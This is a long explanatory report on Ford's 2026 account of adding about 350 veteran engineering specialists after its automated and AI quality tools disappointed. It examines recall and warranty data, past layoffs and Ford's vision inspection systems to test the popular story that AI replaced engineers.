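# Ford's hiring of 350 veteran quality specialists after its automated and AI checks fell short

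## What Ford said in June 2026

In June 2026, Ford executives told reporters that the company had added about 350 experienced engineers over three years, in part because its automated and AI-based quality tools had not delivered what it expected. Ford calls these engineers technical specialists, each the company's expert on one component or technology, and their nickname inside the company is "gray beards". The executives' remarks accompanied the news that Ford had ranked first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality, but the comments about AI drew more attention. Within days, many outlets were describing Ford as a company that had replaced its people with AI and then had to take them back.

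### The survey and the press call

The survey is the Initial Quality Study (IQS), in which the market-research firm J.D. Power asks American buyers and lessees about problems in the first 90 days with a new vehicle. Its score is the number of problems per 100 vehicles (PP100), so lower is better. J.D. Power (2026) published that year's results on 25 June. Ford ranked first among mass-market brands for the first time since 2010, with 152 PP100. Ford had briefed reporters on a press call on Wednesday 24 June, the day before the results were published.

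Ford's written account of its success barely mentions AI. In its release of 25 June, Ford (2026) described a reorganisation that began in 2023, when it put vehicle engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality under one chief. It had since replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in its industrial operations, brought suppliers into development earlier and overhauled its software testing. The release lists the hiring of "roughly 300 veteran engineers" in vehicle engineering among these changes and does not mention AI. In the version for its own website, Ford (2026) added only that AI vision systems were helping plant workers spot anomalies. Neither text said that AI had disappointed the company. Ford told reporters that on the call, where it also gave the larger figure of 350.

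Bloomberg's article of 25 June brought the executives' remarks to a wide readership, and trade publications reprinted it. SupplyChainBrain ran a long version as *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*, and TTNews ran a slightly shorter one as *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*. The headlines name different occupations, since quality inspectors check parts or finished vehicles for defects at the plant, whereas the engineers Ford was hiring review designs. The text of the two versions is nearly identical, and both use the terms "engineers" and "technical specialists" throughout.

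### What Poon and Galhotra said

On the call, Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, praised AI as a tool but said it was "only as good as the information you use to train it". He said Ford had wrongly assumed that "just introducing artificial intelligence and ingesting the design requirements that we had" would give it a high-quality product, and had paid too little attention to engineers who had worked on many generations of vehicles. Poon said Ford needed its most experienced people to train its automation and AI tools in order to improve them.

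Poon said many veterans had left before Ford could use their knowledge to improve the tools, according to Fox Business's *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark*. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) described Poon as vague about why they had left.

Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, who has led the combined industrial organisation since 2023, told reporters that Ford "had been relying more and more on automated quality systems" and had not got the results it wanted. "We brought back technical specialists," he said, and "they hunt for failure points before a part ever reaches the plant floor." He said these engineers were "at the heart" of the turnaround. Bloomberg reported that they now run mandatory meetings to work through quality problems and have reprogrammed AI tools to head off faults earlier.

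Poon was talking about design, though news reports usually combine the two men's remarks into a single admission that AI quality control had failed. A design requirement is a written condition that a part must meet, such as the load a bracket must bear or the temperature a seal must survive. Ford had given its requirements to AI and expected quality to follow. On Poon's account, this left out experience, much of which engineers never write down. In the remarks Bloomberg published, he did not name the tools, say how many parts they had helped to design, or connect them with any particular defect.

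Galhotra's phrase, "automated quality systems", is wider and vaguer. It could cover checks that follow a fixed rule without using AI, such as an electric wrench that measures how tightly it has turned a bolt and stops the line if the figure falls outside a set range. It could also cover machine-vision inspection, in which an AI model trained to tell correct assemblies from faulty ones checks photographs of parts on the line, or automated tests of a car's software. Galhotra did not specify which of these had fallen short, or whether he meant the same tools as Poon.

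Ford made two admissions, one about the material it gave to AI in design and one about how heavily it relied on automated systems for quality. Combined, they sound as if cameras replaced human inspectors on the assembly line, which is a different claim from either. Quartz (2026), for instance, opened its report by saying that Ford had relied too heavily on AI for quality control, and then supported this with Poon's remark about design requirements.

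### Designing quality in and inspecting defects out

Both admissions reflect an old distinction in manufacturing between preventing faults and inspecting for them. A company can try to prevent a fault by changing the design or the process so that the fault is unlikely to arise, which engineers call designing quality in. Or it can check what it has made and correct or reject whatever is wrong, which they call inspecting defects out.

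Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, described a Ford system that uses ordinary smartphones to check hose and electrical connections and alert the operator before the component moves down the line. Like a human inspector, such a system may notice that a worker has left a hose loose on its fitting, but each catch corrects only one vehicle. An engineer reviewing the design months or years earlier would ask why the hose can come loose. Perhaps the fitting doesn't click when the hose is fully on, or sits where the worker cannot see it. A better fitting removes the problem from every vehicle that uses it.

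Inspection also misses bad designs, because it checks only whether a part matches its design. If the design specifies the wrong material for a hose, a correctly fitted hose will pass a camera check but may crack after three winters. Design reviews, in turn, cannot stop a supplier from shipping a bad batch or a worker from forgetting a bolt, so carmakers use both.

The technical specialists' work, as Ford described it, is mostly prevention. They have no daily production duties. They act as "internal auditors" and run compulsory weekly design reviews to find possible failures before the drawings go to the factory. According to Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI*, Galhotra presented this as a general change of approach, from fixing problems after they arose to trying to prevent them during development.

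AI also has a role in prevention, though. In a statement to *Fortune*, a Ford spokesperson credited experienced engineers and AI with "designing quality into our vehicles from day one". The AI tools that the specialists have reprogrammed are also meant to catch problems early. Ford reported a change in how it used AI and had no plan to give it up.

The company's wording shifted a little in the days after the call. Poon had said that AI was only as good as the information used to train it. In its statement to *Fortune*, the company instead described AI as "only as good as the people using it", and it repeated the phrase in a statement that Rosenholtz published in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* on 2 July. Poon's version explains that the tools went wrong because they had learned from poor material. The later version is closer to a general maxim about tools and contains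 no admission about Ford's past practice.

### Recalls and warranty costs

Jim Farley, Ford's president and chief executive, said on Bloomberg TV on 25 June that spending on warranty and recalls was falling, and that with other savings this was worth "literally hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars" to Ford. Asked about quality, he mentioned AI vision systems but gave most of the credit to "old-fashioned hard work".

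The two kinds of spending partly overlap. A recall is a manufacturer's formal campaign to repair a safety defect, or a breach of safety standards, in vehicles it has already sold. In the United States, the manufacturer must notify the federal safety regulator and the owners, and it generally pays for the repair even if the vehicle's warranty has expired. Some recalls cover a few hundred vehicles and others more than a million, so the number of recalls is a poor guide to the number of faulty vehicles.

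A warranty cost is what a manufacturer spends, or sets aside, to repair vehicles under guarantee. Much of it is for repairs unrelated to safety, such as fixing a dead radio, which would hardly ever lead to a recall. Carmakers set aside an estimated amount when they sell a vehicle, then correct the estimate as claims come in, so their accounts for any one year can reflect cars of several ages.

Pickup Truck Talk's *Wait, What?* (2026) contrasted recalls with the J.D. Power survey, which covers the first 90 days of ownership. A recall may follow months or years later, after a fault appears on the road. Ford could therefore lead the survey while it was still, as Bloomberg noted, the most recalled carmaker in America. Galhotra called recalls a "lagging indicator", meaning that they reflect past work more than present work. He expected recalls to fall as newer vehicles replaced older ones, but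 would not give a date.

### How the story spread

News outlets began reporting the story on 25 June. The OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an entry in its online monitor of AI incidents, lists articles from that date by Bloomberg, The Verge, Business Insider, Inc. and others. On 26 June, The Next Web credited The Verge with the first report, and the Indian channel CNBC-TV18 (a different outlet from the American CNBC) also covered the story.

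The AI angle attracted publications that might otherwise have ignored a quality ranking. Pickup Truck Talk published its article on 28 June, and the site's administrator wrote in the comments that he had not planned to cover the ranking until the story about AI came out.

The BBC had covered the story by 29 June, when Quartz cited its report on the experienced engineers who left before Ford could use their knowledge. CNBC followed with a broader report on Wednesday 1 July. PYMNTS's *Companies Begin to Rehire Following AI Job Cuts* summarised that report as being about employers, including Ford, that had seen AI as a replacement for workers and were now rehiring.

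On 6 July Bradley (2026), in *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back*, gave the simplest version of the popular story, in which Ford fired many of its engineers in favour of AI, its products got worse, and it hired the same engineers back. The summary on the OECD's monitor, which is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official views, adds 94 recalls and a number of safety incidents as consequences. The claim that the returning engineers improved quality was part of the story from the start, because Bloomberg had presented the J.D. Power ranking as the result of their work.

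Taken apart, the popular story consists of five claims, and each raises its own question:

1. Ford dismissed these people in favour of AI. Did the technical specialists lose their jobs at Ford, and if so, was AI the reason?
2. The AI failed at their work. Had Ford given AI the work that these engineers do, and how did the tools fall short?
3. The failure caused Ford's recalls. Do the defects behind the recalls trace back to AI or automated systems?
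4. Ford rehired the same people. How many of the roughly 350 had worked there before, and how many came from elsewhere?
5. Their return repaired Ford's quality. Has quality improved by measures other than the 90-day survey, and how much of any improvement is due to the specialists?

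## Ford's recalls and warranty costs, and whether AI caused them

Ford's quality problems began before it hired the technical specialists. In December 2022, Jim Farley told a group of retired Ford engineers that fixing quality would take several years, adding, "We didn't lose it in just one or two years," as McIntyre reported in *Ford Admits It Faces Years of Trouble*. Warranty payments kept rising until 2024, and in 2025 Ford issued more recalls than any carmaker ever had in a year.

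### Recalls from 2019 to 2025

The figures below come from yearly lists of data from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, which records every recall. The lists run from *Ford Motor Company Recalls Reported in 2019* to *Ford Motor Company Recalls Reported in 2025*. A vehicle with two faults counts twice, so the totals overstate the number of separate vehicles.

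| Year | Ford recalls | Vehicles affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 37 | 7.1 million |
| 2020 | 44 | 4.5 million |
| 2021 | 54 | 5.8 million |
| 2022 | 68 | 8.8 million |
| 2023 | 58 | 6.2 million |
| 2024 | 67 | 4.8 million |
| 2025 | 153 | 12.9 million |

Ford issued the fewest recalls in 2019, but they covered more vehicles than in any other year except 2022 and 2025. Two recalls that December, one for a brake valve and one for seat belts that could start a fire, together covered more than a million vehicles.

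Ford's 153 recalls in 2025 were about double the previous annual record, which was 77 according to Fox Business' *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts issued this year*. Nearly 60 of the 153 covered fewer than 1,000 vehicles each, and one covered a single vehicle. Three recalls for rearview cameras covered more than a million vehicles each.

NHTSA (2026) counted 997 recalls of all kinds across the industry in 2025, affecting 31.3 million vehicles and pieces of equipment. Ford accounted for about 15% of the recalls and 41% of the recalled units. Between 2024 and 2025, other companies' recalls fell from 1,006 to 844 while Ford's more than doubled, so the jump must be due largely to Ford itself or to how the regulator dealt with Ford.

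### What the $4.8 billion was

Ford paid $4.78 billion in warranty claims in 2023, 15% more than the year before, according to Warranty Week's *U.S. Auto Warranty Annual Reports* (2024). Ford's financial accounts give one total for ordinary warranty repairs and what the company calls field service actions, meaning recalls and similar repair campaigns. Recalls alone therefore cost less than $4.78 billion, but the accounts don't show how much less. Reports on Ford's troubles often put the cost of its recalls at $4.8 billion a year, a figure that Rogelberg dated to mid-2024 but that matches the 2023 total for warranty repairs and recalls together.

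The total had been $3.95 billion in 2021, according to the financial-data site opencapital.sh. The figures since 2023, in billions of dollars, come from Warranty Week and the warranty note in Ford's 2025 annual report, available on edgar.tools as *Commitments and Contingencies*.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for repairs during the year | 4.78 | 5.83 | 5.73 |
| Set aside for vehicles sold that year | 4.74 | 6.29 | 6.71 |
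| Added for vehicles sold in earlier years | 2.65 | 2.69 | 2.27 |
| Reserve at the end of the year | 11.50 | 14.03 | 17.19 |

The third row shows Ford's corrections to its repair cost estimates. Over three years, the company added $7.6 billion for vehicles it had already sold, because repairs were costing more than expected.

Kumar Galhotra said around the start of 2026 that warranty costs were falling, ArcaMax reported, and Ford told CBS News that they fell by about $500 million in 2025. The annual report doesn't clearly show a drop that large. Warranty payments fell by $98 million. The extra amount Ford set aside for vehicles sold in earlier years fell by $424 million, but the amount it set aside for vehicles sold during the year rose by $413 million, nearly offsetting that drop. Ford's figure may cover something narrower, such as ordinary warranty repairs without recalls.

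Ford has also not yet paid all of its repair costs for 2025. In February 2026, NHTSA listed 17 Ford recalls that still had no remedy for owners more than 60 days after filing. Money for such repairs stays in the reserve until dealers carry them out, which is one reason the reserve can grow while payments fall.

Warranty Week (2025) found that warranty expenses at General Motors (GM) and Tesla had also reached new highs. In 2025, GM added $3.25 billion to its estimated warranty costs for vehicles it had already sold, a larger correction than Ford's, according to Warranty Week (2026). But Ford's warranty claims were higher relative to its revenue. In the last quarter of 2023, they came to 3.95% of product revenue, compared with 2.54% at GM and a long-run industry average of about 2.5%.

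### The 2023 Super Duty launch

A redesigned version of the Super Duty, Ford's range of heavy pickup trucks, went on sale in 2023. Hundreds of quality defects forced Ford to slow production and hold back finished trucks for inspection by hand, at a cost of $1 billion, according to Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It’s Paying To Get That Experience Back*. Ford was paying for inspections to catch defects it had failed to prevent in the design.

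Some faults still reached customers. In July 2023 Ford recalled Super Duty trucks because a closing window might not reverse when it met an obstacle. If the electronic module in the door ran low on power while the window was moving, it could reset and then miss an object near the top edge. Dealers fixed this with a software update (*Ford Recalls*). In another recall that year, Ford (2023) told dealers to replace the instrument panel module on Super Duty trucks, including new ones still in stock, because the panel could stay dark and hide the speed and warning lights.

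Ford must have settled most of the truck's design by 2022. A camera on the line might have caught some of the assembly errors among those hundreds of defects, but probably not these two. For example, a door module that will reset at low voltage looks the same as a working one.

Charles Poon later said of this period, "We were not effectively solving problems, and we were not effectively preventing problems." The Autopian's *Why Ford Needed ‘Graybeards’ To Fix Problems AI Couldn’t Even See* quotes the remark, which he made to Automotive News.

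### The consent order on late recalls

Ford's largest penalty came from a recall it had already carried out. The fault was in the rearview cameras of 2020 models, built in about 2019 and 2020. Pickup Truck Talk's *NHTSA fines Ford $165M for failure to meet federal recall requirements* (2024) lists the F-150, Explorer, Mustang and Transit among them. A poor electrical connection could blank or distort the image, according to Center for Auto Safety's *2020 Ford Explorer*. Dealers replaced the whole camera, which suggests that the bad connection was inside the unit, where an assembly-line inspector could not have seen it.

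The dispute was about timing. NHTSA contacted Ford in July 2020 about drivers' complaints, Ford produced data showing high failure rates on several models at a meeting a month later, and the recall followed in September, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *NHTSA Fines Ford $165M, Orders Overhaul of its Process for Issuing Recalls*. The recall covered 620,246 vehicles. NHTSA began investigating the recall's timing in August 2021, and Ford added 24,000 vehicles in March 2022, as Mondal wrote in *Ford fined $165m over delayed rearview camera recalls* (2024).

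In November 2024 Ford and NHTSA signed a consent order, a settlement in which a company accepts a penalty and agrees to change its conduct. NHTSA had concluded that Ford recalled the vehicles too slowly, gave the agency inaccurate or incomplete information and failed to file required quarterly reports on other recalls. Ford disputed these findings but accepted a penalty of $165 million, the second largest in the agency's history. According to NHTSA, Ford paid $65 million at once, the agency deferred another $55 million, and the remaining $45 million was for work required by the order, including better analysis of safety data, a laboratory for imaging low-voltage electronics and a system for tracing components to individual vehicles. The penalty did not include the cost of replacing the cameras.

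The order also required Ford to check that every recall from the previous three years had covered all the vehicles it should have, and to file a new recall for any that had not. An outside monitor oversees the work, and the order runs for three years with an option for a fourth.

### A camera recall in October 2025

Ford's second-largest recall of 2025 was also for rearview cameras, but on much older vehicles. In October Ford recalled 1,448,655 vehicles because the camera image could be distorted, intermittent or blank in reverse. According to Fox Business, they were Explorers, Tauruses, C-Maxes, Escapes, Flexes, Fusions, Fiestas and Mustangs from 2015 to 2020. Ford had dropped five of these eight models from its American range by the end of 2020. Engineers specified the oldest of these cameras more than a decade before the recall.

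A month earlier, Ford had recalled nearly 1.9 million vehicles from 2015 to 2019 for a similar fault. NHTSA, which counts only vehicles in the United States, recorded 1,456,417 of them. Together, the two recalls account for 2.9 million of the 12.9 million vehicles in Ford's total for 2025, more than a fifth. The vehicles in these two recalls were all about five years old or older.

Ford's annual report does not list the cost of the October recall separately. Ford estimated a charge of $570 million for another 2025 recall. That recall covered nearly 700,000 crossovers whose fuel injectors could crack, leak and cause a fire. The charge comes to about $820 a vehicle, though the cost varies widely with the repair. In February 2026, NHTSA still listed the injector recall as lacking a remedy.

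### Why recall counts lag, and why they can rise when a company looks harder

A recall usually needs a pattern of failures, which takes time to build up. In January 2024 Ford recalled about 1.9 million Explorers from 2011 to 2019 because a strip of trim beside the windscreen could come off. By then it knew of 14,337 warranty reports of loose or missing trim. One year's recall total therefore includes faults from many production years. Even if Ford's engineers had improved every design since 2023, they would not have prevented either of the big camera recalls of 2025.

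The number of recalls also depends on how thoroughly a company looks for defects. According to Autoblog's *10 Car Brands With the Most Recalls in 2025*, Farley attributed the 2025 record to Ford's adding inspectors and engineers to find problems earlier, even if that meant more recalls. As chief executive, he has an interest in that explanation, but an outside critic gave a similar one. Michael Brooks, who directs the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told LaReau (2025), in *Ford has spent 18 months trying to fix quality problem*, that Ford would look like "a quality disaster" to anyone unaware of the pressure NHTSA had put on the company.

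The regulator's totals fit that explanation. NHTSA separates recalls that it influenced, for example through an investigation, from those that manufacturers began on their own. Influenced vehicle recalls rose from 40 in 2024 to 102 in 2025, while the rest fell from 910 to 789. These totals do not show how many of the 102 were Ford's, but from November 2024 the consent order required Ford to reopen old recalls, and the surge began within months.

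Searching harder for defects explains when the recalls came, but not why there were so many defects to find, since the vehicles already had them. The 2025 recalls are therefore fairly good evidence that many of the cars Ford built over the previous decade were defective, but poor evidence about the cars it was building in 2025.

### Where the faults came from

The recalls can be sorted only roughly into design faults, faulty supplier parts, assembly mistakes and software errors using NHTSA's short titles. Most of the titles give an effect, such as a blank screen or an oil leak, but not its cause.

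Assembly mistakes are the easiest to identify. Fifteen of the 153 recall titles for 2025 describe something loose, missing, misaligned or wrongly fitted, such as improperly secured seat-belt bolts, an incorrect fuse or a wrongly assembled steering gear. Those 15 recalls cover about 419,000 vehicles, or 3% of the year's total, and 11 of them cover fewer than 1,000 each. The true share is probably larger, because recalls with titles such as "loss of steering from front control arm separation" may also result from badly tightened joints, though some bolts that come loose on the road were tight when they left the plant.

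These are the faults that machine-vision inspection is most likely to catch, if a camera is pointed at the right spot. A wrong fuse or a missing label is visible. A bolt with too little torque often looks normal, but a wrench that measures torque would detect it.

Four large recalls for failing parts cover about 2.4 million vehicles. The parts are fuel pumps, fuel injectors, rear brake hoses and seat-belt cables that corrode, and all of them can look sound when new. The recall titles don't show whether the supplier made a part badly or made it correctly to a poor specification from Ford, which can be hard to determine even by examining the part.

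Only three titles mention software, but its role was larger than that suggests. According to NHTSA, a wireless software update could at least partly repair about 2.4 million of the Ford vehicles recalled in 2025, compared with 391 in 2024. A fault that new code can fix is usually either in the existing code or one that code can work around, and a photograph of the assembled car shows neither kind.

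When the recalls are grouped by effect, rearview camera failures were the largest group, with 18 recalls covering nearly 5 million vehicles. They fall into more than one of these categories, because a blank image can come from bad wiring, a bad camera or bad software.

### Whether AI caused the recalls

An AI inspection tool can be said to have caused a recall only if Ford relied on the tool to catch the defect, the tool missed it, and the people or methods the tool replaced would have found it. The tool must therefore have been in use when Ford designed or built the vehicle.

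Ford's two in-house vision systems came too late to have caused most of the recorded problems. Ford rolled out MAIVS (Mobile Artificial Intelligence Vision System), which uses smartphones, and AiTriz, which checks live video, from 2024. By then it had built the Super Duty trucks of the 2023 launch, the 2020 models behind the consent order, and all 2.9 million vehicles in the two big camera recalls of autumn 2025. Even on vehicles built after 2024, a camera on the line could not have detected a fuel injector that would crack later or a software error that had not yet appeared. The remaining cases are visible assembly mistakes on recent vehicles. A vision system may have missed some of these, but NHTSA's recall titles do not show whether one was in use at the relevant station.

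The case for blaming automation is stronger if it starts with older tools used in design and testing. Carmakers have long simulated parts on computers before making them, used software to check designs against written rules, and run automated tests on a vehicle's code. Poon's admission concerned design, and Galhotra's wording was broad enough to cover such tools. Poon dated Ford's neglect of its experienced engineers to "prior years" without saying which. The Autopian observed that many of Ford's troublesome vehicles seem to have been developed in the late 2010s and early 2020s. If Ford trusted automated checks more and listened to its engineers less in those years, the recalls of 2025 are roughly what one would expect.

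The many software repairs give this view some support, because the faulty code had passed whatever tests Ford used, and Ford has since overhauled its software testing. But a test can be inadequate without using AI, and a human reviewer might have missed the same errors. Ford has not linked any of these tools to a particular defect. The recalls also include vehicles from 2015, and the later Ford began relying heavily on automation, the fewer of the recalled vehicles that reliance can explain.

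The AI cameras in Ford's plants therefore did not cause the recalls of most of the vehicles, and it is unproven whether AI design and test tools did. The claim that AI caused the recalls may still be partly right, because Ford could have relied on automated checks to make up for engineers it had lost. Carscoops and The Autopian both trace that loss of expertise to Ford's 2019 restructuring, which cut about 7,000 jobs.

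## Who the 350 specialists are and whether they had been laid off

Ford promoted some of its roughly 350 technical specialists from within, recruited others from suppliers and rival carmakers, and brought back an unknown number of former employees. Only those former employees could have lost a job at Ford to AI, and whether any did depends on why they left.

### How Ford described the hiring

Ford and its executives described the hiring several times between June and September 2026, both in writing and through reporters. The last account below comes from *Automotive News*, as Carscoops summarised it.

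| Published | Account | Number | How the specialists got the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | Ford's press release | roughly 300 | "hired" |
| 25 June | Bloomberg, after the press call | 350 | hired, many of them former employees and others from suppliers |
| 29 June | Ford's statement to *Fortune* | more than 350 | "hired" |
| 2 July | Ford's statement to the car site Motor1 | more than 350 | "through internal promotions or new talent" |
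| September | *Automotive News* | around 350 | hired from other carmakers and suppliers, or promoted |

The first three accounts describe all the specialists as hires, but the last two include people who already worked at Ford. The change is clearest in Ford's two written statements, which share most of their wording. Ford told Rogelberg that "we have hired more than 350 experienced tech specialists". In the statement that Rosenholtz published, Ford replaced "hired" with "added through internal promotions or new talent". Ford also softened its explanation. In the first statement, AI's dependence on the people using it was "why" Ford had hired the specialists, and in the second it was "one reason why".

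Ford probably did not invent the promotions to counter news reports that it had laid off engineers in favour of AI, although those reports gave it a motive for rewording the sentence by 2 July. TechSpot had already written, in the week of the press call, that Ford "brought back and promoted" more than 350 engineers. Charles Poon's remarks on the call also fit with promotions. He said Ford had paid too little attention to engineers "that have been with us through many product cycles", which sounds more like people who stayed than people who left.

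Reporters also differed on how many of the specialists were returning. Bloomberg's article, as TTNews reprinted it, used the word "many". The Verge's *Ford had to hire back former engineers to fix mistakes* described Ford as "sometimes bringing back former employees", and Rosenholtz, relaying Bloomberg, wrote "some". None gave a figure, and none of Ford's statements breaks down how many of the 350 were promoted, returning or new.

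The categories may overlap. An engineer who left Ford for a supplier and later came back would belong to both of Bloomberg's groups, and might or might not count as "new talent". Kumar Galhotra's remark that "we brought back technical specialists" is also ambiguous, since he may have meant that Ford revived a type of job. Carscoops notes that the idea of having such specialists is not new.

"Rehired" is therefore accurate for only some of the specialists, while "added", the word Ford used in its July statement, is accurate for all of them.

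### Where the figures of 300 and 350 come from

The lower figure, from Ford's press release, refers to vehicle engineering. Ford did not explain why it gave a higher figure on the press call and in its later statements. The higher figure may include specialists outside vehicle engineering, or it may count promotions as well as hires. Loose rounding could also explain some of the gap.

News reports used one figure or the other. Fox Business took "about 300" from the release, and Moore (2026), in *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality*, wrote "some 300". The BBC reported "more than 300", which is roughly compatible with both of Ford's numbers, and AfroTech repeated the BBC's figure.

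AfroTech's version also changed the occupation, describing the 300 as veteran quality inspectors "who carry the hard-earned wisdom of decades of design". Ford had used those words about engineers, and they make little sense for inspectors.

### Engineers and plant inspectors

In an *Automotive News* interview quoted by The Autopian, Poon said Ford had realised it needed "subject-matter experts in all of our key technology areas". These experts work outside the daily production schedule, unlike inspectors, who must check each vehicle as it comes down the line.

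Ford also added inspectors during the same years, but it hired and announced them separately from the 350 specialists. The best-documented case is Kentucky Truck Plant in Louisville, which employs about 9,000 people and builds the Super Duty pickup and the Expedition, a large SUV. After touring the plant, WardsAuto reported that Ford had added 203 inspectors, 1,200 inspections and 72 technology tests for the new Expedition, which it identified as the 2026 model. Ford's own announcement, by Weborg (2025) in *Built for America*, gives "more than 200 new inspectors" and otherwise the same figures for the 2025 model, so WardsAuto's model year is probably a mistake.

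These inspectors check built parts and vehicles, which has little in common with reviewing designs. At the station for the Expedition's new split tailgate, they check the sensors, the alignment and how smoothly the gate moves. Ford tests each gate up to five times before the customer gets the vehicle. Inspectors also audit finished vehicles against a 166-point checklist. On a track outside the plant, 20 trained drivers listen for squeaks and rattles and note them for engineers to investigate.

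According to Weborg, Ford installed six times as many AI-powered inspection tools for the same launch as for the previous Expedition. The plant therefore gained both inspectors and AI tools, which suggests that Ford was not replacing inspectors with cameras there. It could still have cut inspectors elsewhere, or added fewer in Kentucky than it would have without the cameras.

The plant had done much the same two years earlier. White (2023) reported for Reuters that it had added 300 quality inspectors for the launch of the redesigned Super Duty, as well as more engineers to trace the causes of defects. In spring 2023, workers there were already photographing electrical connections so that software could judge whether they were properly joined, before the wider rollout of MAIVS and AiTriz began in 2024.

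The 300 inspectors of 2023 have no known connection to the "roughly 300" engineers in the 2026 release. The two Kentucky announcements cover about 500 inspectors in total, more than the whole group of technical specialists. Ford did not describe any of these inspectors as people it had previously dismissed.

### How the earlier engineers left

News reports gave little detail about why the veterans whose knowledge Ford missed had left. Moore paraphrased Poon as saying that many "retired or left", while Fox Business and TechSpot wrote only that they had left. "Left" could cover resignations, buyouts and layoffs as well as retirements.

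Ziegler (2026, *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs*) and Bradley wrote that Ford had removed engineers in favour of AI. Bloomberg's article does not include this claim. Rosenholtz wrote more cautiously that Ford "may have rehired employees who were let go in favor of using AI". The Autopian wrote that Ford had admitted firing the people with the expertise, but in the passages it quotes from *Automotive News*, Poon does not mention firing anyone.

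The only removals in Ford's release are of senior leaders, who were not the engineers in the popular story.

### Ford's job cuts from 2019 to 2023

Ford laid off salaried staff in the years before and during the hiring. The largest round came in 2019 under Jim Hackett, then chief executive, when Ford cut about 7,000 salaried jobs worldwide, roughly a tenth of its white-collar workforce. According to Carscoops, Hackett said he wanted to make the company more agile and less bureaucratic and to flatten its management. Money was also a reason. In an email to employees that year, which The Autopian quotes from Reuters, Hackett called 2018 "mediocre by any standard" because Ford's operating margin was 4.4%, about half of what he thought appropriate.

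About 1,500 of the roughly 2,300 people who left in the United States in that round took voluntary buyouts. Such offers tend to attract people close to retirement, so a company can lose many of its most experienced engineers without dismissing them.

In August 2022 Ford cut about 3,000 more jobs, 2,000 salaried and 1,000 agency, mainly in the United States, Canada and India. Farley and the executive chairman, Bill Ford, told staff in a memo that the company had to reshape itself for electric and connected vehicles and that its costs were uncompetitive. Reports a month earlier had suggested as many as 8,000 cuts, some of them in Ford Blue, its combustion-engine division, according to techyes' *Ford layoffs 3000 workers employees*. Argo AI, a Ford-backed self-driving start-up, also laid off about 150 people that summer.

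Two more rounds of job cuts followed in 2023. In February Ford announced that it would cut 3,800 jobs in Europe over three years, about 2,800 of them in engineering. It said that electric vehicles needed less development work than combustion ones and that it wanted a leaner business. In June it laid off more staff in North America, many of them engineers. Press reports put the total at 1,000 or more, including contract workers. Ford said this round would lower its costs and match its workforce to its plans.

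Ford did not give AI as a reason for any of these cuts. Generative AI is also unlikely to have been an unstated reason for the first two, because OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022. Older forms of automation are harder to rule out. Ford may have cut engineering jobs more deeply in 2019 because managers expected simulation and automated checks to cover the lost work, but its public explanations contain no sign of this.

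Farley, Ford's chief executive, later predicted that AI would replace "literally half of all white-collar workers", a remark that Rosenholtz cited alongside the news of the hiring. His forecast was about white-collar work in general, and it is not evidence about why Ford's engineers had left several years before.

Ford's job cuts may still explain part of its shortage of expertise. If so, Ford lost the engineers for reasons of cost and strategy, then relied too much on automated tools in their absence. AI would have been a poor substitute for them, but not the reason they left. The size of the cuts is consistent with this explanation. The 350 specialists equal 5% of the jobs Ford cut in 2019 alone, so even if all of them were returning employees, Ford would have restored only a small part of what it cut.

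Ford said in June 2026 that it had added the specialists over the previous three years, so the hiring must have begun at about the time it was laying off engineers in North America. It was apparently cutting some kinds of engineers while recruiting others.

### How many lost their jobs to AI

The public record does not show that any of the 350 specialists lost a job at Ford because of AI. Some had never left Ford, others came from elsewhere, and those who returned may have retired, resigned, taken a buyout or been laid off.

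That does not prove the number is zero, because a company's stated reasons for layoffs can be incomplete and Ford has an interest in presenting its past decisions favourably. But the claim that Ford dismissed these people in favour of AI needs its own evidence. The reports that make this claim rely on Ford's admission that its tools disappointed, which does not show why the people left.

Ford could largely settle the matter by publishing how many of the 350 it promoted, rehired or recruited from elsewhere, and when and how the rehired specialists had left. Planning documents from the 2019 to 2023 rounds of job cuts would show whether managers had counted on automation when choosing which engineering jobs to cut. Interviews with returning engineers would also help, though they might not know why Ford chose their jobs. Carscoops names one specialist, Samuel Matt, but doesn't say whether Ford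 promoted, rehired or newly recruited Matt.

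## What Ford's automated and AI quality systems do

Ford uses automated quality tools in three main areas. Cameras check assemblies on the production line, AI works from written requirements while engineers design parts, and automated systems test a vehicle's software before it reaches customers. Ford has published the most about the cameras, which many news reports took to be the AI that failed, and the least about the design tools, which are closest to the technical specialists' work.

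### Cameras on the assembly line

Ford used machine vision to inspect vehicles before it had its present systems. Vision Systems Design's *Vision system creates 3D model of Ford cars* (2013) describes cameras that three assembly plants used only to find dirt in the paint. At Dearborn, 16 cameras took more than 1,000 images of each truck, and software combined them into a 3D model of the body.

MAIVS, the smartphone system, can check many parts. It grew out of a partnership with IBM that began in 2020, according to WardsAuto (2026). Ford presented it at a trade show in 2022, where LaPlante (2022), in *Mobile Artificial Intelligence Vision System*, described an Apple mobile device running IBM's inspection software. AiTriz followed at the end of 2024, according to MVPro Media's *From Recall Crisis to Vision-Driven Precision*. Ford uses it at the Dearborn Truck Plant, which builds more than 300,000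 F-150 pickups a year. MENA TECH's *Ford Uses Two Different AI Systems for Quality Control in Its Factories* reports that the two systems check that workers have installed the right interior trim and fitted every electrical connection properly.

Only AiTriz dates from 2024. MAIVS was already in use when Ford launched the redesigned Super Duty in 2023, so, going by the dates, it could have missed some of that truck's assembly faults.

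### A vision check, step by step

If a worker doesn't push an electrical connector into its socket until it clicks, the connector may work at first and then shake loose on the road.

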